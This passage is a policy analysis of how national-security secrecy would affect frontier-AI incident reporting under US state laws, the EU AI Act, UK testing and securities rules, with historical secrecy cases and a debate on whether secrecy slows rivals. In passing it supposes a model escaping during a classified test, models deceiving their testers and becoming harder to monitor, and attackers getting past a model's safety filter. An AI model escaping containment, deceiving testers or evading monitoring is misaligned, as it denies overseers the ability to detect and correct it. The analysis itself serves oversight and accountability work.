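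New York could partly make up for a gap in California because its office may pass incident reports to other governments. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The reports would stay exempt from disclosure under New York's records law. California's exemption covers reports submitted to its Office of Emergency Services under SB 53, so California officials would need to check which exemption, if any, protects a copy from New York.

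The public would learn nothing in April unless the developer chose to publish its short description. California's officials must produce an anonymized summary of incidents each January from 2027, and New York's must do the same from 2028. The April escape might appear in both states' summaries in January 2028, nearly nine months later, as one incident at an unnamed company. Illinois's first summary is due a year after that. Officials in all three states must leave out anything that would compromise national security.

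### The same week with only a request

Now suppose the developer ran the test for itself, with no federal contract. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, an NSA official calls and asks the company to tell nobody because the country is at war. No statute or order requires the company to comply.

All three reports are still due by their original deadlines. If the developer misses them, it faces the same fines and has no federal defense. It can still accommodate much of the request, because the states don't require it to explain the software flaw or describe how the model got out. It could also tell the states about the call. California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" national security before they pass a report on, and New York officials may consider it.

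Some executives might decide that staying on good terms with the federal government is worth $3 million. But a covered employee could tell the California or Illinois attorney general that the company had missed a report, and the attorney general could then demand the facts directly. California's Rob Bonta did this after the Hugging Face attack by serving OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can make public facts that would have stayed confidential in an incident report. In a war, the federal government could try to keep secret evidence out of the case, but it would have to make that claim to a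 judge.

Whether the company receives a binding instruction or a request determines how much state officials are entitled to know, but it may make no difference to the public. The public cannot see the incident reports in either case, and gets a full account only if the company is free to publish one and wants to.

### Where an employee can take a concern

California and Illinois protect "covered" employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. In California they can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. Illinois also lets them report to its emergency management agency. The developer can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them.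 Neither law lists journalists among the people they can report to.

California gives covered employees strong formal protection. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees in California must rely on general whistleblower laws, as must all employees in New York, because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

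These laws don't authorize anyone to give classified facts to a person without clearance. An engineer worried about the April escape could lawfully tell California's Attorney General that the company had missed its deadline, if that fact was not classified, but could not explain the classified flaw. This restriction doesn't apply to an employee who knows only about the company's own research, with no government information in it.

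For the classified part, the words "a federal authority" in both state laws are useful, because they include federal officials who can lawfully receive it:

- Inside the company, the employee can go to a supervisor with the right clearance and a need to know. The anonymous channel that state law requires is unsuitable unless the company has approved it for classified material.
- The agency that owns the information has an inspector general, an internal watchdog. For the NSA test that would be the NSA's or the Pentagon's, and for nuclear secrets the Energy Department's.
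- Employees of intelligence contractors can use a 1998 law to bring an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees of Congress. They normally start with an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The agency head then has seven days to forward it. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee can approach the committees directly, after giving notice and following instructions on how to do so securely.
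- An employee who lawfully holds the information and thinks it should not be classified can challenge the marking. The agency should give a first written answer within 60 days, and the employee can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies.

The 1998 law covers some AI dangers poorly. An urgent concern must involve a serious problem in an intelligence activity, and a difference of opinion about policy doesn't qualify. The escape during the NSA's test might qualify. A general fear that the developer's next commercial model was unsafe probably would not, although the employee could still report the unclassified reasons for that fear to a state.

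Federal law also forbids reprisals against contractors' employees who use the approved channels, but the ban is hard to enforce when the reprisal is the loss of a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left decisions about who may hold a clearance largely to the executive branch. California's law could help an engineer whom the developer fired, but no state court could order the government to restore the engineer's clearance.

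## What developers would still owe to Europe and to investors

A valid federal secrecy measure overrides a conflicting state law, but it can't repeal a European one. During a war, a developer that sells its models in the European Union would still have to send safety reports to regulators in Brussels, and one that sells shares to the public would still have to describe its risks to investors. European regulators keep most of what they receive confidential, so Europe's rules would do more to inform officials than the public.

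### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, must test the model, reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

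The Act sets out these duties in a few lines, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies the detail. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains. A developer that rejects it, as Meta did in 2025, has to prove compliance some other way. The Code allows different omissions from each document:

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What the developer may leave out |
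|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company approving it | Nothing |
| Report on each model | Normally by the time the model goes on sale, with regular updates for the most capable models | Only what national security laws require |
| Serious incident report | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, with later updates | Only what other EU law requires |
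| Details of the model's design and tests | On request, for at least 10 years after release | The Code gives no exception |

The exception for model reports covers any national security law "to which Signatories are subject", so an American company can rely on American law. But the law has to require the redaction, so a phone call from an NSA official isn't enough. Incident reports have no such exception. American secrecy law isn't EU law, so a developer that cuts a fact from an incident report to obey American law departs from the Code. The drafters may not have intended this difference, and the AI Office might choose to overlook the departure.

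A model report under the Code reveals much more than the reports developers publish. It contains all test results relevant to serious risks, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test, and an outline of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. A government at war would probably object most to that outline.

The safety framework must also describe whether governments influence the developer's decisions to release a model, and through what process. A developer taking part in the 2026 federal review would therefore have to explain to the EU how the review affects its releases, although the White House has refused to publish the review's rules. If those rules are properly classified, the developer could not describe them fully without breaking American law.

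Little of this reaches the public. The Act requires European officials to protect trade secrets and national security interests. The European Commission's Code calls for developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Code doesn't call for them to publish incident reports.

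The Act does not apply to AI systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a commercial model stays covered even if the US Air Force also uses it. The exclusion also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, while the duties on systemic risk apply to the underlying models. A developer couldn't easily use the exclusion to escape those duties.

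The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that models already on sale when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

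### When American law forbids what Europe demands

Suppose a developer has applied to patent the filter that blocks hacking requests to its model, and the Patent Office has placed a secrecy order on the filter. On Wednesday, March 3, 2027, the developer learns that someone got past the filter and used the model to steal patient records from a hospital in Lyon. The hospital keeps running, so the developer has the five days that the Code allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and its first report is due on Monday, March 8. If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations, the developer would have had only two days.

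The developer can write the first report without explaining how the filter works. That report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the company's response. The conflict arises over the root cause, because the developer must eventually explain which inputs the attacker used and why the safeguards failed. It must provide this information as it becomes available, in updates at least every four weeks, and in full within 60 days of resolving the incident.

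The developer could redact the explanation. It would tell the AI Office that the filter had failed, for how long and for how many users, and that American law prevented it from saying more. It probably couldn't tell foreign officials about the secrecy order itself, and the AI Office's duty of confidentiality wouldn't lift that ban.

The developer could also ask for permission to disclose the rest, which the defense agency behind the order might give if the EU promised to handle the material as secret. The US government can move fairly quickly for a large company that cooperates. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic chose not to challenge the June 2026 export controls on its models in court, and that the government let a limited set of vetted users back in on June 26, two weeks after the controls began. But most of Europe's deadlines for a first incident report are shorter than two weeks.

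Withdrawing the model from Europe would end most of the developer's future duties there, but the developer would still have to explain the attack in Lyon. Withdrawal would also hurt European customers, including hospitals that use the model to find flaws in their own software. A developer that has published its model weights can't withdraw them.

If the developer refused to explain, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times what it would risk in California, New York and Illinois combined for a first missed report. But the company would pay that fine, while an employee who broke the secrecy order could go to prison.

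Most lawyers would probably advise the developer to redact the report and ask for permission at the same time. The Commission has to keep its fines proportionate, so it would have trouble justifying the maximum against a developer that was obeying a criminal law. The greater danger is that the Commission decides it can't judge the filter without the missing analysis and orders the developer to restrict the model until it can.

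Europe's power to test a model itself would conflict more directly with American law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter the department sent Anthropic in June. If a developer received a similar letter, the AI Office's testers would need a license. The developer could probably still send Brussels its own findings, but Brussels would have no independent way to check them.

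### British tests of American models

The British government now publishes information about American models that the US government no longer does. CAISI stopped issuing reports in June 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has continued. On December 1 it released *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about two OpenAI models that had broken into its hardest simulated company network.

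The network, called Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| OpenAI model | Result | Median time to break in | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
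| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had some advantages an ordinary attacker would lack. Their cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the NSA's classified tests presumably measure much the same ability. AISI published its results 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. In July, it also published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, despite the pause in CAISI's own reports.

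AISI depends on the developers' goodwill for this access and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American testers had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Anthropic did not explain its decision, which doesn't seem to have become a fixed policy, because AISI's December report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* describes a test of a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

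Washington could end AISI's access with an export letter. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June directive shut out even cyber defenders from partner countries. AISI could still publish results it already had, unless British secrecy rules or its agreement with the developer prevented it. Those results would soon be out of date. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network, and by December two models had beaten the hardened one.

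AISI could also keep testing models with public weights and any American model still on sale in Britain. But it would have to test closed models with the developer's safeguards on, so the tests would show how well the safeguards work, not what the model could do for someone who had stolen it.

If Britain were an ally in the war, the American government might prefer to let AISI keep its access but make the results secret. Britain already protects classified information that the United States shares, so AISI's staff might learn more about American models but publish less. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner quoted by The Next Web, argues that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could make testing a condition of sale in Britain, but a developer that could not get an American license would probably leave the British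 market.

### What a listed developer must tell investors

Anyone can read the documents a company files to sell shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic published its filing on October 26, 2026, and devoted 90 pages of it to risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also told investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026).

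Some of the warnings concern the government. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports a similar warning about lost revenue and disruption.

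Almost any secrecy measure would still allow warnings this general. But they are of limited use to the public, because disclosure under securities law is based on what would matter to a reasonable investor. For example, a filter that fails for a week could endanger hospital patients without affecting the share price.

Secrecy would keep specific facts out of company filings. eCFR's *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* prohibits documents that companies file to sell shares from containing information that an agency has classified under an executive order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* applies the same ban to later reports to investors.

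The company can't decide alone that a fact is classified. Before filing, it must take the information to the agency concerned and get a written statement that it is classified or that the agency is still deciding. The company files this statement in place of the missing information and may rely on it as the reason for the omission. This is much stricter than the state AI laws, which leave redactions to the developer. A developer that omits an important fact at an official's spoken request, with nothing in writing, gets no protection from these rules.

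The phrase "pursuant to Executive order" also leaves a gap, because Restricted Data is secret under a statute and a patent secrecy order isn't a form of classification. A developer still couldn't disclose information covered by either, but the securities rules would give it no clear procedure for explaining the omission.

A company like Anthropic would have to leave out of the filing an NSA test result showing that a new model was unusually dangerous. Anthropic could still describe the June shutdown of its models and what it cost, because it had announced the government's letter itself. Investors might also learn the size of a loss without its cause. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified program in its aeronautics division without identifying the program.

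Investors might be the first outsiders to learn that someone had stolen a model's weights. The state laws don't require a report if the theft hurts nobody. But a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires a listed company to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is important to investors. The Attorney General can delay the disclosure, at first by up to 30 days, by telling the Commission in writing that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

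If officials classified the theft, the developer would also have to be careful with its general warnings. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook for presenting the misuse of its users' data as a mere possibility when it had already happened. A developer whose weights had already been stolen might mislead investors in the same way by warning that hackers "could" steal them, but it could not lawfully disclose the theft. It would have to remove the warning or agree on new wording with the agency. A reporter who compared two years' filings might notice the change, which could be the only public sign of the theft.

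## What earlier secrecy did to accident reporting

American officials and companies have used security rules to hide safety failures. Government records show how they did it in three cases: a uranium leak in Tennessee, a chemical explosion in West Virginia, and radiation experiments on people in the 1940s. The records are good evidence that secrecy hides failures but much weaker evidence that it causes accidents, and some secret programs appear to have been very safe.

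### A uranium leak in Tennessee

Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company, makes fuel for the Navy's reactors in Erwin, Tennessee. In 2004 it also began diluting weapons-grade uranium there for commercial power plants. That May the Energy Department's Office of Naval Reactors sent a classified letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plant. The office objected to how much the commission had made public about Erwin and a similar plant in Virginia.

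In August the commission's staff began treating most information about the two plants as "Official Use Only", a label for sensitive but unclassified material. They removed more than 1,740 documents from the public archive, according to CBS News' *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*. They also put the label on the policy itself, so outsiders could not read it.

On March 6, 2006, about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked into a glovebox (a sealed work cabinet) and across the floor on the commercial side of the Erwin plant. If enough had collected in the glovebox or in a nearby elevator pit, it could have started a nuclear chain reaction. At least one worker would then probably have died or become acutely ill, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006; Dissemination of Information* (2007). Workers had reported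 a yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times before, but their supervisors assumed it was natural uranium left over from a test and did not fully investigate.

Some outsiders learned of the leak, though Erwin's residents received no official notice. The commission's chairman, Klein (2007), told Congress that Tennessee's radiation regulators had received the inspection documents as the commission issued them, and that an inspector had spoken to Erwin's mayor within weeks. The commission also reported the leak internationally without naming the plant.

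Members of the public also lost their legal right to request a hearing. In February 2007 the commission ordered the company to improve its safety practices and gave the public 20 days to request one. *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (Wald, 2007) reported that staff had marked the order "Official Use Only", so nobody outside could find out about it. Klein acknowledged that the commission had not explicitly considered hearing rights when it adopted the policy.

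The leak became public in May 2007, 14 months after it happened, because a 1974 law requires the commission to report its most serious events to Congress every year. Even then, the commissioners had to take a special vote to name the plant. After two senior members of Congress protested, the commission published the order in July with a new period for requesting a hearing. It did not fine the company. On August 31 it overturned the 2004 policy, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC to Release Documents Regarding Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies* (2007).

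These records leave little doubt that secrecy hid a serious failure from the public. They do not show that anyone wrote the policy to avoid blame. The policy was 18 months old when the leak happened, and Naval Reactors had given the commission specific examples of published information that could be a security risk. The records also do not show that secrecy caused the leak, since the supervisors already had the warnings they needed.

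### A chemical explosion in West Virginia

On August 28, 2008, a tank exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. The tank happened to fly in the opposite direction from another tank, about 80 feet away, that held nearly seven tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

The Chemical Safety Board, a small federal agency that investigates and publicly reports on such accidents, planned to present its early findings to residents at a meeting on March 19, 2009. In February, Bayer told the board that many documents it had already handed over contained "sensitive security information". The label came from a 2002 port security law, which covered the plant because it had a barge terminal. The board could keep the documents, but its staff risked fines or dismissal if they revealed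 protected information. The board's chairman postponed the meeting.

The chairman estimated that Bayer had marked about 2,000 pages, including operating procedures, insurance audits and a map of the site (Bresland, 2009, *Testimony of John S. Bresland*). Bayer's lawyers argued that even documents the company had prepared to comply with safety rules could be secret if its security assessment mentioned them.

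In April a House subcommittee asked Bayer's chief executive, William Buckner, to explain. *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2012) records his answers. Buckner conceded that Bayer had been "motivated in part by a desire to prevent the public debate" over storing MIC. He also accepted that an internal presentation from January had given only one reason for confidentiality, that the board might recommend storing less MIC or none.

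Bayer said it also had genuine security concerns, and a local police chief told the same hearing that someone with bolt cutters could get into the plant from the river unnoticed. But few of the documents seem to have contained real secrets. Bayer's outside lawyers concluded that about 12% of those they reviewed qualified for the label. The Coast Guard, which enforces the port law, had reviewed none of them. It did review the board's slides for the public meeting, and Bresland told the hearing that it had asked for one deletion, the time of day when the plant moved MIC.

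The law also encouraged companies to mark too much information as secret. A company could face a penalty for failing to mark a real secret, but the Coast Guard's witness, Rear Admiral James Watson, knew of no penalty for marking harmless information.

The board held its meeting on April 23, five weeks late. Watson thought the case showed that agencies could protect both safety and security, and the short delay gives him some support. But the dispute created a lot of work for the board, which had only 37 employees. Bresland said it "has just about killed us." The board put its investigation of a deadly sugar refinery explosion on hold while staff dealt with Bayer's claims.

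Congress changed the port law that October so that nobody could use the label to conceal a violation or prevent embarrassment. The Chemical Safety Board published its full findings in *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), and Bayer stopped making MIC at the plant the same year.

Bayer's silence on the night of the explosion had nothing to do with security law, as Buckner agreed. A guard told the county's emergency center only that there was an emergency, while officials tried to decide whether to tell residents to stay indoors. West Virginia responded with a law that requires companies to report an industrial accident within 15 minutes or face fines of up to $100,000. An AI developer can also fail to report an accident without any secrecy rule, if it gives nobody the job of informing outsiders.

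### An order to hide human experiments

In the 1940s, doctors working for the atomic bomb project injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn what the body does with it. Most of the patients did not know what they had received. The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over the project's work at the start of 1947.

In a memo sent on April 17 of that year, the commission told its office in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, not to release any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify documents on such work as secret (transcribed in Valtin, 2012). The same memo states that the commission's general manager had prohibited further experiments of this kind, but Valtin notes that a later government inquiry found that radiation experiments on people continued.

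The details took decades to emerge. In 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified several of the plutonium patients, and President Clinton appointed a committee to investigate. The committee published its report in 1995, and Clinton apologized for the government's part in the experiments.

The memo states its motive more plainly than any other document in these cases, and it gives no security reason. The memo alone does not show how many papers staff withheld because of it, or whether publishing them would have prevented any harm. Today's classification rules forbid acting on such a motive, so an official who did would probably not put it in writing.

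### Secret programs with good safety records

The Navy's nuclear reactor program, whose managers asked for the Erwin policy, is the best example of a program that was both secret and safe. The Navy has operated reactors since the 1950s, keeps much of their design classified and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. In 1991 congressional auditors reviewed the program's laboratories and sites and found no significant deficiencies. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* used the program as a benchmark for NASA. The board credited the program with reporting problems quickly through more than one channel and insisting that managers hear minority opinions.

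This evidence is fairly strong but has gaps. The claim about accidents comes from the Navy, and outsiders cannot easily check for smaller failures at sea. However, a major accident would have been hard to hide for seventy years, and the auditors did not work for the program.

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion of Security Issues* (2007), the transcript of a closed meeting, an official describes the naval fuel line at the Erwin plant as "largely event-free" since mid-2004. The commercial line that leaked had the same owner and the same secrecy policy. This is one official's remark about three years at one plant, but it suggests that what happened inside each line mattered more than how much the public knew.

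The two lines also show how secrecy can spread. Naval Reactors wanted to protect its own work, which had strict internal checks, but the resulting policy also hid a new commercial operation that was performing badly. The same could happen at a frontier developer that tests a model for the NSA and sells it to the public. Rules that suit the classified work could also hide failures in the commercial product, whose customers have no cleared inspector acting for them.

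### When openness helped an attacker

Naval Reactors and the Coast Guard argued that published details could help terrorists. Neither publicly cited an attack that had used such details, and the letter containing Naval Reactors' examples was classified. Their concern was reasonable, but outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence was.

Software provides a clearer case. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools it had apparently stolen from the NSA. A month later, criminals or spies used one of them in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organizations had not installed it.

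This is strong evidence that publishing working attack code can cause harm within weeks, but weaker evidence for keeping incidents secret. The NSA had reportedly known about the flaw for years before Microsoft fixed it, and hospitals were exposed throughout. An incident report can also warn hospitals about an attack without including the code.

### Signs that a security rule is protecting someone from blame

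An outsider who cannot read a secret document can still look at who claimed secrecy, when, and how much the claim covers. The earlier cases suggest six signs of misuse.

| Sign | Earlier example | Could outsiders see it in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal papers give reputation, lawsuits or policy as the reason | The 1947 memo and Bayer's January 2009 presentation | Rarely, unless a court, Congress or a whistleblower obtains the papers |
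| The claim comes only when publication is near | Bayer marked documents after learning of the public meeting | Yes, if someone records the date of each claim |
| The claim covers information that is normally public | Bayer marked reports of earlier incidents and releases | Yes, by comparing a developer's new reports with its old ones |
| The company under investigation applies the label and nobody checks it | The Coast Guard reviewed none of Bayer's documents | Yes, since state AI laws let developers decide what to redact |
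| The label covers whole documents or subjects | Most information about the Erwin plant | Usually, from the size of the redactions |
| The secrecy rule is itself secret | The 2004 policy on Erwin | Yes, if outsiders know that the rule exists |

These signs vary widely in strength. A written motive is close to proof, but it is the sign outsiders are least likely to see. Late timing is suspicious but can be innocent. Bayer said it had never before considered how the port law applied to an accident investigation. A developer might likewise realize only after an incident that part of its report was classified.

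The last two signs are weak evidence of motive. Erwin showed both, and nobody has produced evidence that officials were avoiding blame. The White House's 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models also shows both, because officials have withheld all seven pages of it. That is a good reason to suspect that the secrecy is too broad, but not enough to accuse anyone of a cover-up.

For AI, the most useful sign is probably a change in what a developer normally publishes. Suppose a developer reports how often each of three successive models deceived its testers, then omits the figure for the fourth on national security grounds. Anyone could see the omission, and a regulator could ask whether the result had become worse and which official had asked for the redaction.

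### Where the comparison with AI fails

These cases cannot show how often secrecy hides accidents. They are known because the secrets came out, and the record lacks both the failures that stayed hidden and many secret programs that worked well.

AI failures are also easier to hide than most industrial accidents. People felt the Bayer explosion ten miles away, so the company could dispute only the explanation. If a model deceives its developer during a test, the only evidence may be in the company's logs. The Erwin leak is a closer match because it stayed inside a building, but the commission had inspectors stationed at that plant, and frontier developers have no such inspectors. The public learned which plant had leaked because the commissioners voted to name it, but the yearly summaries that California and New York will publish leave out developers' names.

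The case for temporary secrecy can be stronger in AI, though. A precise account of how someone got past a model's safeguards might let thousands of people do the same until the developer fixes the problem, whereas nobody in another country could use an account of Bayer's faulty startup to blow up a plant. The Coast Guard's single deletion from the board's slides is still a useful precedent, because it removed the detail an attacker could use and left in the causes of the accident.

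In all three cases, the secrecy was imposed when the country was not fighting a declared war. (The plutonium injections began in 1945, during the Second World War, but the memo came two years later.) Members of Congress questioned the secrecy at Erwin and in West Virginia within months of learning about it, and the officials and executives involved had to respond. In a war, legislators might be slower to ask, and a company that had marked too much information as restricted could say it was only being careful.

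## Whether secrecy slows a rival

Secrecy that hides accidents may still be justified in a war if it slows the enemy. Nobody seems to have measured directly whether secrecy slows rivals in AI. The available evidence comes from older inventions and from how quickly rivals match the leading models, and it supports secrecy much more strongly for some kinds of AI information than for others.

### The argument for locking down the labs

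In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that American developers were handing China their most important secrets, those behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), "on a silver platter". AGI is AI that can do any mental work a person can.

He wanted to protect model weights and training methods. A thief who copies the weights gets a finished model without paying to develop it. He thought the weights of 2024 were not yet worth much to China, but that the danger would come once a model could do AI research, because a country that stole it could automate its own research and erase the American lead.

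He thought training methods needed protection immediately because developers were already inventing the techniques that later models would use. He estimated that stealing them would help China as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party).

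Aschenbrenner also considered secrecy a safety measure, because a country with a lead of a year or two could slow down to make its systems safe, while a lead of a month or two would force it to race. He answered the objection that strict security slows research by arguing that the United States would do better at 90% speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen.

Nearly all his proposals are defenses against theft, such as vetting staff and cutting data centers off from the internet. The leading developers had already mostly stopped publishing their methods by then. His argument does not require a developer to hide a failed safety test from the public, so an official who cited him to justify hiding one would be taking the argument further than he did.

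### The argument against building AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, once thought openness would start a race that the least careful developer would win. He had changed his mind by April 2025, when he published the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He now expected rivals to race as hard as they could regardless of what American companies announced, and he expected China to learn what was happening through spying. He pointed out that the Soviet Union knew about the atomic bomb even though the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress.

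Kokotajlo worried mainly about the effects of secrecy at home. Only a few dozen people would check whether the most capable AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak. The people best placed to notice an AI deceiving its developers might never see it, and the few people who controlled an obedient AI could use it to seize power.

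He proposed that once developers' internal models reached a set level of ability, the developers should publish the models' scores and a written case that the models were safe, but not the weights. They should also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. He accepted that some bad actors would learn things sooner as a result, but thought China would already know most of it and that safety arguments would not help anyone build faster.

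The claim that China will find out anyway is the weakest part of the case against secrecy. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, but one case doesn't show that every secret leaks, and secrecy may still keep information from criminals and smaller countries, which have fewer spies. Giving thousands of researchers access to a model would also make it easier for a rival to collect its answers and train on them.

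Even so, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree less than their titles suggest. Both take Chinese espionage very seriously and want to prevent the theft of model weights. A developer could keep its training methods secret, as Aschenbrenner wants, and still publish its test results, as Kokotajlo wants. They conflict mainly over unreleased models, whose abilities Kokotajlo would reveal and a wartime government would most want to hide.

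### The graphite measurement

Aschenbrenner takes his example from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. A reactor of the kind physicists were trying to build in 1940 needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Graphite and heavy water were the leading candidates. That autumn Enrico Fermi finished measurements suggesting that graphite would work. Leo Szilard, a fellow physicist, urged him not to publish them. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed.

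Early in 1941, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg, got it wrong and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no American figure to check his result against. They turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and according to Mark and Scher ignored graphite for the rest of the war.

Aschenbrenner says this choice "ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort", which is probably too strong. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, argued in 1941 that impurities had spoiled Bothe's result, and the German army seems to have stayed with heavy water partly because very pure graphite would have cost too much. Germany also spent far less than the United States did. Fermi's silence may well have delayed the Germans, but it is hard to say by how much.

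Fermi's figure was easy to keep secret because it was a single result that few people knew, and the secrecy mattered because the rival had made a mistake. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer's knowledge of which promising training methods fail at large scale. A rival without that knowledge might waste months on a method that won't work. Fermi's figure also had almost no value to public safety in 1940, so withholding it did the public little harm. Withholding a report that a widely used model has failed would do more harm, because such a report does have value to public safety.

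### What patent secrecy did to invention

Patent records provide a much larger test. During the Second World War, the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, roughly one in 25, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) found records of 8,475 of these applications and used the sudden end of the orders to study their effects.

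The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. Gross traced 1,143 new words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Until 1945, words from the secret patents were no more common in books and other patents than words from the non-secret ones, but that year their use jumped. This is good evidence about what the public could read, but it can't show what German or Soviet spies knew.

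Secrecy hurt American companies. The more of a company's wartime patent applications the government made secret, the more likely the company was to stop patenting in those fields, through at least 1960. The effect was concentrated among small companies and those without wartime research contracts. Some of them may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks a real drop in research is more likely, because if companies had only stopped applying for patents, large ones would have reacted more strongly than small ones.

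To measure the effect on later inventors, Gross compared secret patents filed early and late in the war. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 was secret for only months. He counted how often later patents cited each one as related earlier work, using non-secret patents of the same type and year as a baseline. Among companies without government research contracts, later inventors were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent from 1945 than one from 1940. He found no such effect for government contractors, who could get permission to share their inventions.

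Secrecy also delayed sales. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs, but almost none from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference had gone. (This is one company, and its customers may have found substitutes elsewhere.)

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied more recent secrecy orders, on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they examined the older public patents that the secret inventions built on. They compared 505 of these with 1,244 similar patents whose follow-up inventions the Patent Office had published normally.

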